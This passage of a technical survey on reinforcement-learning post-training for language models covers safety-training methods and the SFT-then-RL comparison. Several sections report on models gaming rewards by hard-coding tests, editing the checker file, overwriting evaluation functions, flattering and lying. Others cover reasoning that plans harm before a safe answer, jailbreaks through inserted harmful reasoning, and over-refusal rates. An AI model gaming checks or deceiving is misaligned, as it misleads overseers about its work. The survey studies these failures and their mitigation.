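In the opening example, this lets the model learn from the four unaided failures. Each token gets its own score, so there is still a training signal when every attempt earns the same reward. Training needs no hinted attempts, so the question of a shared baseline does not arise. There is also no state-distribution gap, because every token follows text that the model wrote itself.

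The score changes the goal of training. Its average over the model's own tokens is minus the KL divergence from the unaided model to the informed one, so raising it teaches the model to write as if it had seen the solution, whether or not this helps it find the answer. For example, if the unaided model starts by testing small cases with probability 0.3 and the informed copy does so with probability 0.03, that opening scores $\ln(0.03/0.3)\approx-2.3$, even if it would have led to the answer. The informed copy doesn't need to search, so training on its probabilities can discourage searching that the unaided model does need.

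Scoring also fails to reach steps that the model never samples. If the key step has a probability of one in a million without the solution and 0.9 with it, it will almost never appear in an attempt. The trainer could instead compare the two models' full probability distributions at each position, but the result depends on the choice of distance. Minimising forward KL pushes the step's logit up by 0.9, while minimising reverse KL pushes it up by only about 0.00002, because the reverse KL push is proportional to the model's own probability for the step.

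A teacher can also supply the next token directly as a supervised target. As in DAgger, the model's own outputs then determine the situations, and the teacher provides the labels. The model may still be very unlikely to write the target tokens itself, but they are at least targets for situations it actually reaches.

On-policy samples alone do not guarantee good results. OPSD, which uses on-policy self-distillation, fell far short of GRPO in the experiments on Adaptive Reference Guidance.

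A student can learn more from a more capable scorer, as it did with KDRL on the logic puzzles in the PIVOT experiments. But KDRL also lowered the student's accuracy on the AIME contests below its starting level. The student had written all of the training attempts itself, so an unsuitable target can evidently do damage even when the samples are on-policy.

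## What does redirection do when the aim is safer behaviour?

Most of the guidance described so far is meant to help the model succeed, but in safety training the inserted text or instruction may make success harder.

### Recovering from another model's bad reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and the opening of that thinking strongly affects what follows. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, using StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, gave safe answers to 58% of the requests on average. When they had to continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, the average fell to 37%.

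Their training method, RECAP, gives the model practice at recovering from such openings. The training set has 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that an overcautious model might refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For half of the harmful and harmless requests, the trainer begins the model's response with 500 words of bad reasoning. This text comes from a 7-billion-parameter model with weak safety training for harmful requests, and from a copy of that model that the researchers fine-tuned to refuse for harmless ones. The mathematics problems have no inserted text, so about a fifth of the training set has it.

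The model finishes the reasoning and writes an answer, which alone determines the reward. RECAP masks the inserted text, as BREAD does with expert prefixes. Without the mask, a successful recovery would give the harmful opening a positive advantage, and the model would learn to write such openings itself.

Bad openings also make more groups usable. RECAP trains with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail. After ordinary DAPO training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 97% of the StrongREJECT requests safely, but only 79% when its reasoning began with harmful text. If all requests were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures about 23% of the time without the harmful text and 84% of the time with it.

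The table gives scores in percent. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests that are disguised, for example as role play. XSTest measures how often the model helps with harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, harmful opening | WildJailbreak | XSTest | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
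| Llama 8B, ordinary RL | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
| Llama 8B, RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 91.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen 14B, before training | 68.7 | 49.2 | 34.4 | 96.0 | 86.4 |
| Qwen 14B, ordinary RL | 99.0 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 96.8 | 88.8 |
| Qwen 14B, RECAP | 99.0 | 98.1 | 91.7 | 96.8 | 90.0 |

The WildJailbreak gains of 14 to 16 points are the most informative because that test had no inserted reasoning, so practice at recovering from such reasoning also helped on prompts without it. The effect on over-refusal depended on the model. Ordinary RL made Llama refuse more harmless requests, and RECAP avoided this. Qwen did not have this problem under ordinary RL. Mathematics scores did not fall.

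RECAP also remained effective when an attacker wrote the model's entire reasoning, leaving it to write only the answer. Under this attack, Llama answered safely 98.1% of the time after RECAP training, compared with 70.3% after ordinary RL.

When every harmful request had a bad opening, the model was less safe than when an intermediate share did. Peng and colleagues suggest that it never learned to start safe reasoning by itself. When the openings were good and already pointed towards refusal, the model could earn its reward by continuing them, and it ended up less safe than after ordinary RL. Good openings help in hard mathematics because difficult steps remain after them, whereas a refusal is easy to finish.

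### Does the source of the bad reasoning matter?

The family of the model that writes the bad openings seems to matter little. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with openings from a Qwen-based model and, separately, from a small Llama model. It scored 90.7% on WildJailbreak with the Qwen openings and 89.9% with the Llama ones, against 80.7% for ordinary RL. But both sources were other models, and DAgger's logic suggests that a model should learn more from its own mistakes, since those lead to the situations it will reach in use.

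*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) starts from the model's own unsafe reasoning. During training, a separate guard model checks each token of the reasoning. If it flags two tokens in a row, the trainer cuts the reasoning at the first flagged token and stores this opening with the request. The model later continues from these openings and gets a reward of 1 if it recovers. New openings replace the oldest, which keeps the collection close to the current policy.

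The next table gives the average percentage of safe answers on four jailbreak benchmarks.

| Training | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 74.9 | 86.3 | 81.6 |
| RECAP | 78.3 | 91.1 | 80.2 |
| Self-ReSET | 90.6 | 94.4 | 91.9 |

Self-ReSET led on all three models, and its XSTest scores stayed between 96% and 98%. RECAP gave no benefit on Qwen3-8B, although Peng and colleagues had found a clear gain on the smaller Qwen3-4B. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed outside openings cover too few of the errors that a stronger reasoning model makes.

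However, the methods differ in more than the source of their openings. Self-ReSET also cuts each opening where it starts to go wrong, keeps refreshing its collection, and prioritises requests that the model recently failed on. To isolate the effect of the source, a run would have to keep these features and take the openings from another model.

Neither Self-ReSET nor RECAP does well against H-CoT, an attack that inserts reasoning to make a harmful request look legitimate. Self-ReSET raised the share of safe answers to 23.5% on the Qwen model and 37% on the Llama model, compared with 2% and 10.5% for RECAP.

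### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

RECAP and Self-ReSET reward only the final answer, so a model can reason towards helping with a harmful request, refuse only in the answer, and still earn full reward. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. It counts reasoning as safe if the model recognises the harm and acts on it in at least one sentence, or if a guard model finds no harm in the reasoning as a whole. It then checks whether the reasoning and the answer agree.

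When tested on StrongREJECT with harmful openings, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RECAP answered safely 99.4% of the time. Its reasoning and answer matched only 70.9% of the time, so in about 29% of responses a safe answer followed unsafe reasoning.

Their own method, SARA, keeps RECAP's bad openings and changes the reward for harmful requests:

$$R=\tfrac12\,R_{\text{reasoning}}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)+\tfrac12\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

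A safety model gives the two scores, $R_{\text{reasoning}}$ and $R_{\text{answer}}$, which lie between 0 and 1. $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the number before the first one that recognises the harm and acts on it. If no sentence does, $k=N$ and the model gets no reward for its reasoning. If the reasoning has ten sentences, the model keeps the whole reasoning score when the first sentence does this, and half when the sixth is the first to do so.

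| Reward | Reasoning recognises harm | Safe answer | Reasoning and answer agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening: answer only (RECAP) | 57.8 | 99.4 | 70.9 |
| Harmful opening: overall safety of reasoning only | 64.2 | 99.4 | 84.4 |
| Harmful opening: SARA | 75.1 | 97.4 | 85.3 |
| Ordinary prompt: answer only (RECAP) | 71.0 | 98.8 | 96.3 |
| Ordinary prompt: overall safety of reasoning only | 65.4 | 97.4 | 96.0 |
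| Ordinary prompt: SARA | 72.8 | 95.4 | 96.4 |

With harmful openings, SARA halved the disagreement but lowered answer safety by two points. The trade-off looks worse on ordinary prompts, where unsafe answers rose from 1.2% to 4.6% while agreement barely changed. Rewarding only the overall safety of the reasoning achieved almost the same agreement under attack, with a smaller loss of answer safety.

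Zhou and colleagues call the mismatch deceptive, but a mismatch doesn't establish intent to deceive, because a model that starts badly and then recovers without saying why also counts as one. Rewarding the reasoning is also risky. The paper cites earlier evidence that training pressure can make reasoning a less reliable sign of what a model is doing, so a higher score may partly reflect better-looking reasoning.

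### Asking the model to refuse, then removing the request

A model that complies with harmful requests may still be able to recognise them. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tells a frozen copy of the model that a request is harmful and that it should refuse. A guard model discards unsafe responses, and *THINKSAFE* then fine-tunes the model on the rest, without the instruction. Like RGPO's hinted attempts, these responses enter training without an importance ratio, and only if they succeed.

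They also work out how much the instruction distorts the training data. Of all distributions that contain only safe responses, the closest to the original model in KL divergence is the model's own safe responses in their original proportions. Adaptive Reference Guidance has the same kind of ideal, with correct solutions in place of safe responses. The instruction changes the proportions by the factor

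$$w(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x,\text{instruction})}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

which is the inverse of the off-context ratio. If $w$ is the same for every safe response, the proportions don't change, however much more often the model refuses. Otherwise, the extra divergence is at most $\ln(1+V)$, where $V$ is the variance of $w$ among safe responses divided by its squared mean. Suppose the instruction makes half of the safe responses, by probability, twice as likely and the other half 18 times as likely. The mean is then 10, the variance is 64 and $V$ is 0.64. The bound is 0.49, and the true value is 0.37.

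Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with online RL on Qwen3-0.6B. The safety score averages the rates of harmful answers on three benchmarks and the rate of refusals on harmless requests, so a lower score is better. In the on-policy self-distillation run, the privileged information was the refusal instruction.

| Training | Safety score (lower is better) | Reasoning accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
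| None | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL loss on harmless requests | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |

ThinkSafe was safer than GRPO and took about a seventh of the time, with slightly lower reasoning accuracy. The refusal instruction may explain the safety gain better than the choice between fixed and fresh data, because self-distillation used the same instruction with fresh samples and reached almost the same safety score. Under GRPO, the model had to produce refusals without the instruction. The comparison covers only the smallest model.

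The instruction clearly helped on Qwen3-8B. ThinkSafe lowered the safety score, where lower is safer, from 19.6 to 4.5, while a version without the instruction ended at 21.3. That version kept a request only if all five sampled responses were safe. A request that the model handles safely half the time would pass only 3% of the time, so the data contained few of the requests the model most needed to learn from. Lee and colleagues note that ThinkSafe depends on safety knowledge the model already has, and may not work on a base model without safety training.

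### Recontextualization: when the mismatch is the method

The methods above assume that the reward accurately measures good behaviour, but often it doesn't. For example, a test suite may pass code that cheats, and human raters may prefer flattery. *Specification gaming* means exploiting such flaws to score well without doing what the developer wanted.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) keeps the flawed reward and changes the prompts. The model responds to a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. The trainer scores the responses as usual, then swaps in a prompt that permits or even requests the misbehaviour before computing the update. The model thus learns to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour.

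Suppose a flawed checker gives a reward of 1 for a lie and 0 for the truth. The model lies 5% of the time when prompted to be honest and 60% when told it may lie. The table shows how much one update raises the logit for lying under the prompt that permits lying, with the average reward as the baseline.

| Where the samples come from | Correction | Push towards lying |
|---|---|---|
| The permissive prompt | None needed | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
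| The honest prompt | None | 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 |
| The honest prompt | Exact off-context ratio | 0.24 |

The exact ratio gives each lie a weight of $0.6/0.05=12$ and each truthful answer a weight of about 0.42. These weights restore the original push towards lying, which the trainer wants to avoid. The corrected update is an unbiased estimate of the reward's true gradient, but here the reward itself is wrong.

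Without the correction, the policy-gradient update in this example still increases the rate of lying, but more weakly. Supervised training on selected responses can lower the rate, because it moves the model towards the share of lies in the data. If selection by the flawed checker raises that share from 5% to 20%, training still moves the rate of lying under the permissive prompt from 60% down towards 20%.

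### What recontextualization achieved and what it cost

Azarbal and colleagues report that recontextualization prevented the model from learning four kinds of gaming: overfitting to evaluation criteria, writing code that special-cases incorrect tests, overwriting the evaluation function, and sycophancy.

The overfitting experiment gives the best evidence that the effect comes from the mismatch between the sampling and training prompts. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 responses to each task, a judge picked the best by a criterion that was easy to game, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the winners. Using the same prompt for sampling and training increased gaming, whether that prompt was neutral, discouraging or encouraging. Gaming fell only when the training prompt was more permissive than the sampling prompt. Encouraging misbehaviour during sampling but not during training produced a model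 that gamed its tasks even when the labels were perfect.

In the sycophancy experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base for three rounds on responses selected by their quality score plus a quarter of their sycophancy score. Recontextualization reduced sycophancy and matched the quality of standard training on prompts that invite flattery, but the model followed instructions somewhat less well. The table gives scores, in percent, on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval, which rates general quality.

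| Sampling prompt | Training prompt | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 60.1 | 23.3 |
| Neutral | Neutral | 57.6 | 31.8 |
| Against sycophancy | Neutral | 55.5 | 31.9 |
| Against sycophancy | For sycophancy | 55.4 | 30.0 |
| Neutral | For sycophancy | 55.5 | 29.3 |

Recontextualization lowered IFEval scores by about two points relative to standard training, which makes sense because the method trains the model on responses that don't do what the prompt asks. In an experiment on deception, for example, every training prompt told the model to lie, but only a quarter of the responses were deceptive at the start. It was also harder to deliberately make recontextualized models misbehave, which may be welcome in use but makes it harder to debug a training environment.

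Recontextualization can also do worse than ordinary GRPO when the reward is reliable. In the deception experiment, a lie detector helped set the reward for Llama-3.1-8B. When the detector caught 95% of lies, ordinary GRPO cut deception from 11.2% to 4.4%. Recontextualization, which sampled under a neutral prompt and trained under one that asked for lies, cut it only to 6.0%. So a developer who doesn't know how reliable the reward is can't be sure that recontextualization will help.

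With a weaker detector, which caught 70% of lies, recontextualization reduced deception and beat standard training, but clipping makes this result hard to interpret. The first runs used an importance ratio that often fell outside GRPO's clip range, so many responses dropped out of the update. This slowed all learning, including learning to deceive. Random prompts worked about as well as recontextualization, and so did ordinary training with a similarly skewed ratio. The researchers now advise against importance sampling between the two prompts.

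Other researchers have a different worry about the off-policy samples. If a model cheats when told to, the instruction is probably the cause, and training may only strengthen that link. If it cheats despite being told not to, adding permission afterwards doesn't explain why it cheated, so reinforcing the response could encourage cheating in general. The reasoning in the response may also be worse, since the model may have acknowledged the rule and decided to break it. One proposed remedy is to reject sampled responses that would be too unlikely under the training prompt, which limits the shift without reweighting the remaining responses.

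One variant would swap the prompt only for responses that a monitor flags. Fewer updates would then be off-policy, and instruction-following might suffer less. But misbehaviour that the monitor misses would still be reinforced under the normal prompt.

### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) changes training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour, for example by telling the model to hard-code a solution that passes the tests. The paper used supervised training on existing responses, but in RL the model can both sample and train under such a prompt, which keeps the samples on-policy. The developer removes the request when the model is deployed, and the misbehaviour should disappear with it. The method aims for this dependence on the prompt, which is a failure when a hint is used to teach mathematics.

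*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with other remedies. In its environment, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also edit the file that checks the result. The checker sets the training reward, and the researchers separately record whether the model solved the puzzle. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. RL then amplified the cheating until the model cheated in 96% of its final test responses.

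| Remedy | Cheating | Genuine solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to cheat | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction not to cheat | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for detected cheating | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing cheating examples before fine-tuning | Near zero | About 78% |

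Inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once the researchers removed the request to cheat, but it also reduced genuine skill. A model that obeys an instruction to cheat can earn full reward without practising the puzzle. Penalties and clean data worked better, but they require a way to detect cheating, which is easy in this environment because every cheat alters a file. Khalifa and colleagues didn't test recontextualization, which might preserve more practice because it samples honest attempts. However, the collapse under the strict instruction suggests that prompts that discourage cheating can damage performance too.

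Inoculation can also appear to work because the prompt changes between training and testing. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* attributes part of the measured effect to this change in at least some cases. A model may learn to misbehave whenever it sees a particular string, whatever the string means, and useful skills learned alongside the misbehaviour might then stay tied to the string too. In one replication, a random string worked about as well as a real inoculation prompt, so irrelevant prompts are an important control. They failed to prevent gaming in the overfitting experiment with GPT-4.1-mini, which suggests that the prompt's meaning mattered there. However, they worked about as well as real inoculation prompts in the first GRPO runs on deception.

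## Does guidance during RL beat supervised training followed by ordinary RL?

A developer with expert solutions can run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on them first and ordinary RL afterwards. Mixed methods, which use the solutions during RL, are more complex, so they are only worthwhile if they beat this two-stage pipeline. LUFFY appeared to beat it, scoring 50.1% in mathematics against 48.2%, and many later papers with the same SFT setup reported similar leads. But Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that the SFT baselines were too weak, mostly because of faulty software.

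### Two software faults

The more damaging fault was in DeepSpeed, a library that helps large models fit into memory. A GPU often can't process a whole batch of solutions at once, so the trainer splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates the weights once. To save GPU memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer, which computes the update, in the computer's main memory. From September 2024, the code copied gradients there only for the first micro-batch. If a trainer split 64 solutions into eight micro-batches, the model learned from only eight solutions. Training still ran, so the fault was easy to miss. The note to DeepSpeed's repair, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, confirms that the later gradients were lost.

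The other fault was that OpenRLHF, a training program, averaged the SFT loss within each mini-batch and then averaged the results, instead of averaging over all the tokens in the batch. If one mini-batch has 1,000 tokens and another has 4,000, each gets half the weight, so a token in the shorter one counts four times as much as a token in the longer one.

Yan and colleagues ran SFT in OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed, but LUFFY in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. The optimizer fault therefore weakened the baseline but did not affect LUFFY. The averaging fault was less one-sided, because early versions of verl had it too. Limozin and colleagues corrected this fault when they re-ran LUFFY and ReLIFT.

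They also repeated the SFT stage on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fixing each fault in turn. The table gives average scores in percent on five math benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

| SFT software | Average |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimizer repaired | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl, as an independent check | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

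Repairing the optimizer recovered almost the whole gap. The gain from repairing the averaging is about as large as the variation between runs.

The faults may not fully explain the low SFT score in the LUFFY paper. Its SFT model averages 44.4% on the same six benchmarks, almost four points below even the faulty re-run. One possible reason is that the optimizer fault does more harm when a trainer splits each batch into more micro-batches, and the two teams used different hardware.

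SRFT's SFT baseline was weak for another reason. Fu and colleagues trained it with a tenth of the learning rate and twice the batch size used in the LUFFY paper. In the re-test, SFT averaged 48.3% with their settings and 53.8% with the LUFFY paper's. Using the stronger baseline cuts SRFT's reported lead over SFT on these benchmarks from 7.6 points to 2.1.

### What the corrected pipeline achieved

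Limozin and colleagues then ran RL on LUFFY's training problems, starting from the correctly trained SFT models. They trained LUFFY and ReLIFT themselves and took the other mixed methods' scores from the original papers. The table gives average scores in percent. The mathematics average covers six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and five for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama, mathematics |
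|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY, re-run | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT, re-run | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT, published | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| Hybrid Post-Training, published | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT, published | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

The two-stage pipeline beat the best mixed method by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. Its scores are means of three runs, each with new random seeds in both stages. The mathematics averages varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The LUFFY and ReLIFT re-runs used one seed each. LUFFY scored 3.8 points lower in the re-run than in its paper, but the two-stage pipeline also beat the published score by 6.9 points.

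The Llama comparison is slightly uneven because the published scores come from runs with a simpler prompt. Llama could follow the longer prompt after correct SFT, but the original researchers had found that it couldn't without that training.

The results also weaken the claim that SFT damages performance outside mathematics. In the LUFFY paper, SFT followed by RL averaged 44.8% on other subjects. The corrected pipeline averaged 59.9%, higher than LUFFY's score. After SFT alone, the model scored 24.6% on GPQA, about what guessing would score on four-option questions, but RL raised this to 40.6%. SRFT's published average of 62.5% on other subjects is still higher than the corrected pipeline's, though other teams haven't been able to match SRFT's mathematics results.

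A supervised stage removes much of the problem that guidance is meant to solve. After SFT, Llama began RL with a training reward of about 60%, while LUFFY and ReLIFT never exceeded 30% in 500 steps. If every problem were equally hard, a model that succeeds 60% of the time would produce both successes and failures in 98% of groups of eight attempts. Real problems vary in difficulty, so some groups would still contain only failures, but far fewer than before.

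### Compute and expert data

The short version of the pipeline, with 50 RL steps and a higher learning rate, also took less compute than the mixed methods. Limozin and colleagues estimate that it used $3.6\times10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, against $6.7\times10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.8\times10^{19}$ for ReLIFT. They give no total for the 500-step version, but their formula gives about $14.5\times10^{19}$ if responses average 4,200 tokens throughout, more than twice LUFFY's total. The 500-step version therefore used more compute than the mixed methods to reach 57.0%, but the short version reached 55.6% with less, which is still 2.4 points above SRFT.

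The pipeline uses more expert data. It makes three passes through 46,000 solutions, so it uses an expert solution about 138,000 times, compared with 64,000 for LUFFY and about 8,800 for ReLIFT. A method that uses expert solutions only where the model fails may still be better when they are scarce or expensive, but the re-test did not examine that case.

### Other tests of the two-stage order

Ding, Chen and colleagues reached the same ranking four months earlier in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training* (2025). They fitted a curve to the scores from each Qwen2.5-7B training run to estimate where they would level off. The estimates were 78.1% for SFT followed by RL, 76.9% for SFT alone, 74.3% for the best version of plain RL and 72.7% for LUFFY, the best of three mixed methods.

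The comparison was unequal, because SFT used 889,000 expert solutions and the mixed methods trained on 37,000 problems. SFT also took far more compute to reach its peak, while LUFFY and plain RL quickly reached about 71.5% and then stalled. But the amount of expert data can't explain SFT's lead on Llama-3.2-3B, where training on just 1,000 long, carefully chosen solutions scored 24.0%, against 12.2% for Hybrid Post-Training and 8.5% for LUFFY.

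Ding and colleagues also tested whether a mixed method helps a model that has already had proper SFT, a question Limozin and colleagues left open. Plain RL still did best from that starting point, and SRFT never became stable. The mixed methods looked better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where LUFFY and Hybrid Post-Training learned quickly. Most papers on mixed methods get their main results from that model, which has had heavy mathematical training.

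Separate stages can also work better when the teacher only scores the student's own attempts. In *Sequential Beats Joint*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 60 steps of on-policy distillation, then switched to RL. The student averaged 80.6% on three kinds of logic puzzle, while the best method that combined distillation and RL at the same time, gradually phasing out the teacher, reached 68.9%. With a constant teacher signal, the student stayed near the teacher's level. On the knights-and-knaves puzzles, the teacher scored 56.6% and KDRL, which kept the signal constant, scored 53.7%, compared with 92.6% for the two-stage student. Separating the stages mattered much less in mathematics, where the two-stage student averaged 31.8%, statistically tied with the three strongest of the nine methods it was compared with.

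### Does the result cover prefixes, hints and mid-attempt corrections?

Four of the five mixed methods in the re-test train on complete expert solutions. The exception is Prefix-RFT, which Limozin and colleagues did not re-run. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives some further evidence on prefix methods. It shortens the expert's opening as training proceeds and substitutes the full solution whenever the model fails to finish correctly. MOER averaged 49.1% on the same six mathematics benchmarks, with the same starting model and training data. The paper presents this as a gain over SFT followed by RL, but its two-stage scores are identical to those in the LUFFY paper. The corrected SFT-then-RL pipeline scores 7.9 points higher than MOER.

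POPE and PrefixRL start from models that have already had extensive post-training and work on the problems those models still fail. Another round of SFT may do harm at that point, as POPE found with human-written solutions. Limozin and colleagues, by contrast, started from base models and had solutions from a strong reasoning model. PrefixRL beat SFT followed by RL by a wide margin on its training problems, but its solutions came from the starting model itself, so the model had little new to learn from SFT.

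Scaf-GRPO, RGPO and Off-Context GRPO were compared mainly with plain GRPO and other guidance methods. Scaf-GRPO beat LUFFY, but that no longer implies that it would beat supervised training followed by ordinary RL.

Among the methods that intervene partway through an attempt, PIVOT has the most direct comparison. It did much better than SFT followed by RL on the logic puzzles, but its mathematics baseline is less convincing. The two-stage model did far worse than RL alone on hard problems, and its scores on both AIME contests are identical to the starting model's. The identical scores could be a coincidence, or the result of a failed SFT stage or a copying error. The re-test did not examine the software behind PIVOT's or PrefixRL's baselines, so neither result yet shows an advantage over an independently checked two-stage pipeline.

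### What developers of open models report

Recent technical reports mostly describe separate stages of SFT and RL. *Rufus-Air* (2026) runs SFT, then separate RL stages for reasoning, following instructions and programming. *Limite 1B* (2026) alternates more often, training on a teacher's outputs, then running RL twice, SFT again and RL a third time. SFT was reportedly more efficient in some cases. Neither recipe puts expert solutions into GRPO groups. Li and colleagues report that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 use on-policy distillation, and that GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 first improve the teacher with RL. These choices show what developers found practical, but the reports don't compare them with mixed training.

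### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

Researchers usually have to re-run competing methods themselves, and the results vary widely. On the same six mathematics benchmarks, LUFFY averages 50.1% in its own paper, 48.4% in Zhong and colleagues' run and 46.3% in the re-test. Prefix-RFT falls from 51.8% in its own paper to 44.3% in Zhong and colleagues' run. Their run of TRAPO collapsed and scored 2.0%, although Wu and colleagues had trained other models with it successfully. Official checkpoints don't always resolve the uncertainty. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) suggests that a conservative learning rate may have limited the performance of one of them.

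Some large gaps may have little to do with reasoning. In Zhong and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, LUFFY scored 2.7% on ARC-c and 1.0% on GPQA but 60.7% on MMLU-Pro, the best of the three methods compared. Guessing would give about 25% on the first two, so the model probably gave its answers in a format the checker couldn't parse.

Random variation is another problem. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) trained one GRPO setup with several random seeds, and the scores ranged from 70.0% to 77.7%. MOER leads the next-best mixed method in mathematics by 0.5 points. Averages over several benchmarks vary less than scores on a single test, but a lead that small would need repeated runs to be credible.

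The methods being compared also use different amounts of compute. Yan and colleagues stressed that LUFFY needed only 59% of the GPU time of SFT followed by RL. Much of the extra time went on the long responses that the SFT model had learned from DeepSeek-R1. The re-test's 50-step version shows that most of the benefit of RL can come early, so comparing methods at a fixed number of steps can make the two-stage pipeline seem to need more compute than it does.

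### Test problems the model may have seen

Test problems can leak into the training data. Ding and colleagues used an embedding model to find and remove every test problem that closely resembled one in their training set. This left 237 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and 291 of the 675 in OlympiadBench. Resemblance doesn't prove leakage, but it makes more than half of each benchmark suspect for a model trained on that data.

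Outsiders can't run the same check on the Qwen2.5 models' original training text, because Alibaba hasn't published it. Any leaked problems would help every method that starts from the same model. They could still distort a comparison, because a method that is good at bringing out remembered answers would seem to have taught the model to reason.

AIME 2025 is a safer test because the contest took place after Alibaba released these models. The corrected pipeline scored 29.8% on it, and the best mixed method, Prefix-RFT, scored 26.4%. The ranking is the same, but the gap is only about one problem out of 30. The much larger gap on Llama is better evidence that leaked problems in Qwen's training text don't explain the result.

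### Accuracy on one attempt and on many

Limozin and colleagues report the accuracy of single responses, not pass@k. A pipeline can raise single-response accuracy without widening the range of problems the model can solve at all. When Li and colleagues ran GRPO after SFT on a teacher's solutions, pass@1 rose slightly and pass@32 fell. When the same RL stage followed on-policy distillation instead, it raised average pass@32 from 51.3% to 58.5%.

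*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) ran an RL update and an SFT update in parallel from the same weights at each step. This improved pass@k and preserved the model's abilities outside mathematics, which fell by 5 to 8 points in every recipe based on SFT. But pass@1 was lower than with RL or SFT alone. Mixed training may therefore still be useful when a developer plans to sample many answers or wants to protect general abilities.

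The result of the two-stage pipeline also depends on which SFT model the developer chooses. Kang et al., in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that the model that scores best after SFT is often not the best after RL, and that pass@k with a large $k$ is a better guide. For instance, training only on short examples could raise the SFT score but lower the final one. According to *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, one reason is that expert solutions contain correct steps that the model is unlikely to take on its own. Researchers who pick the SFT model by its accuracy can therefore understate what two stages can achieve, even if their baseline is otherwise sound.
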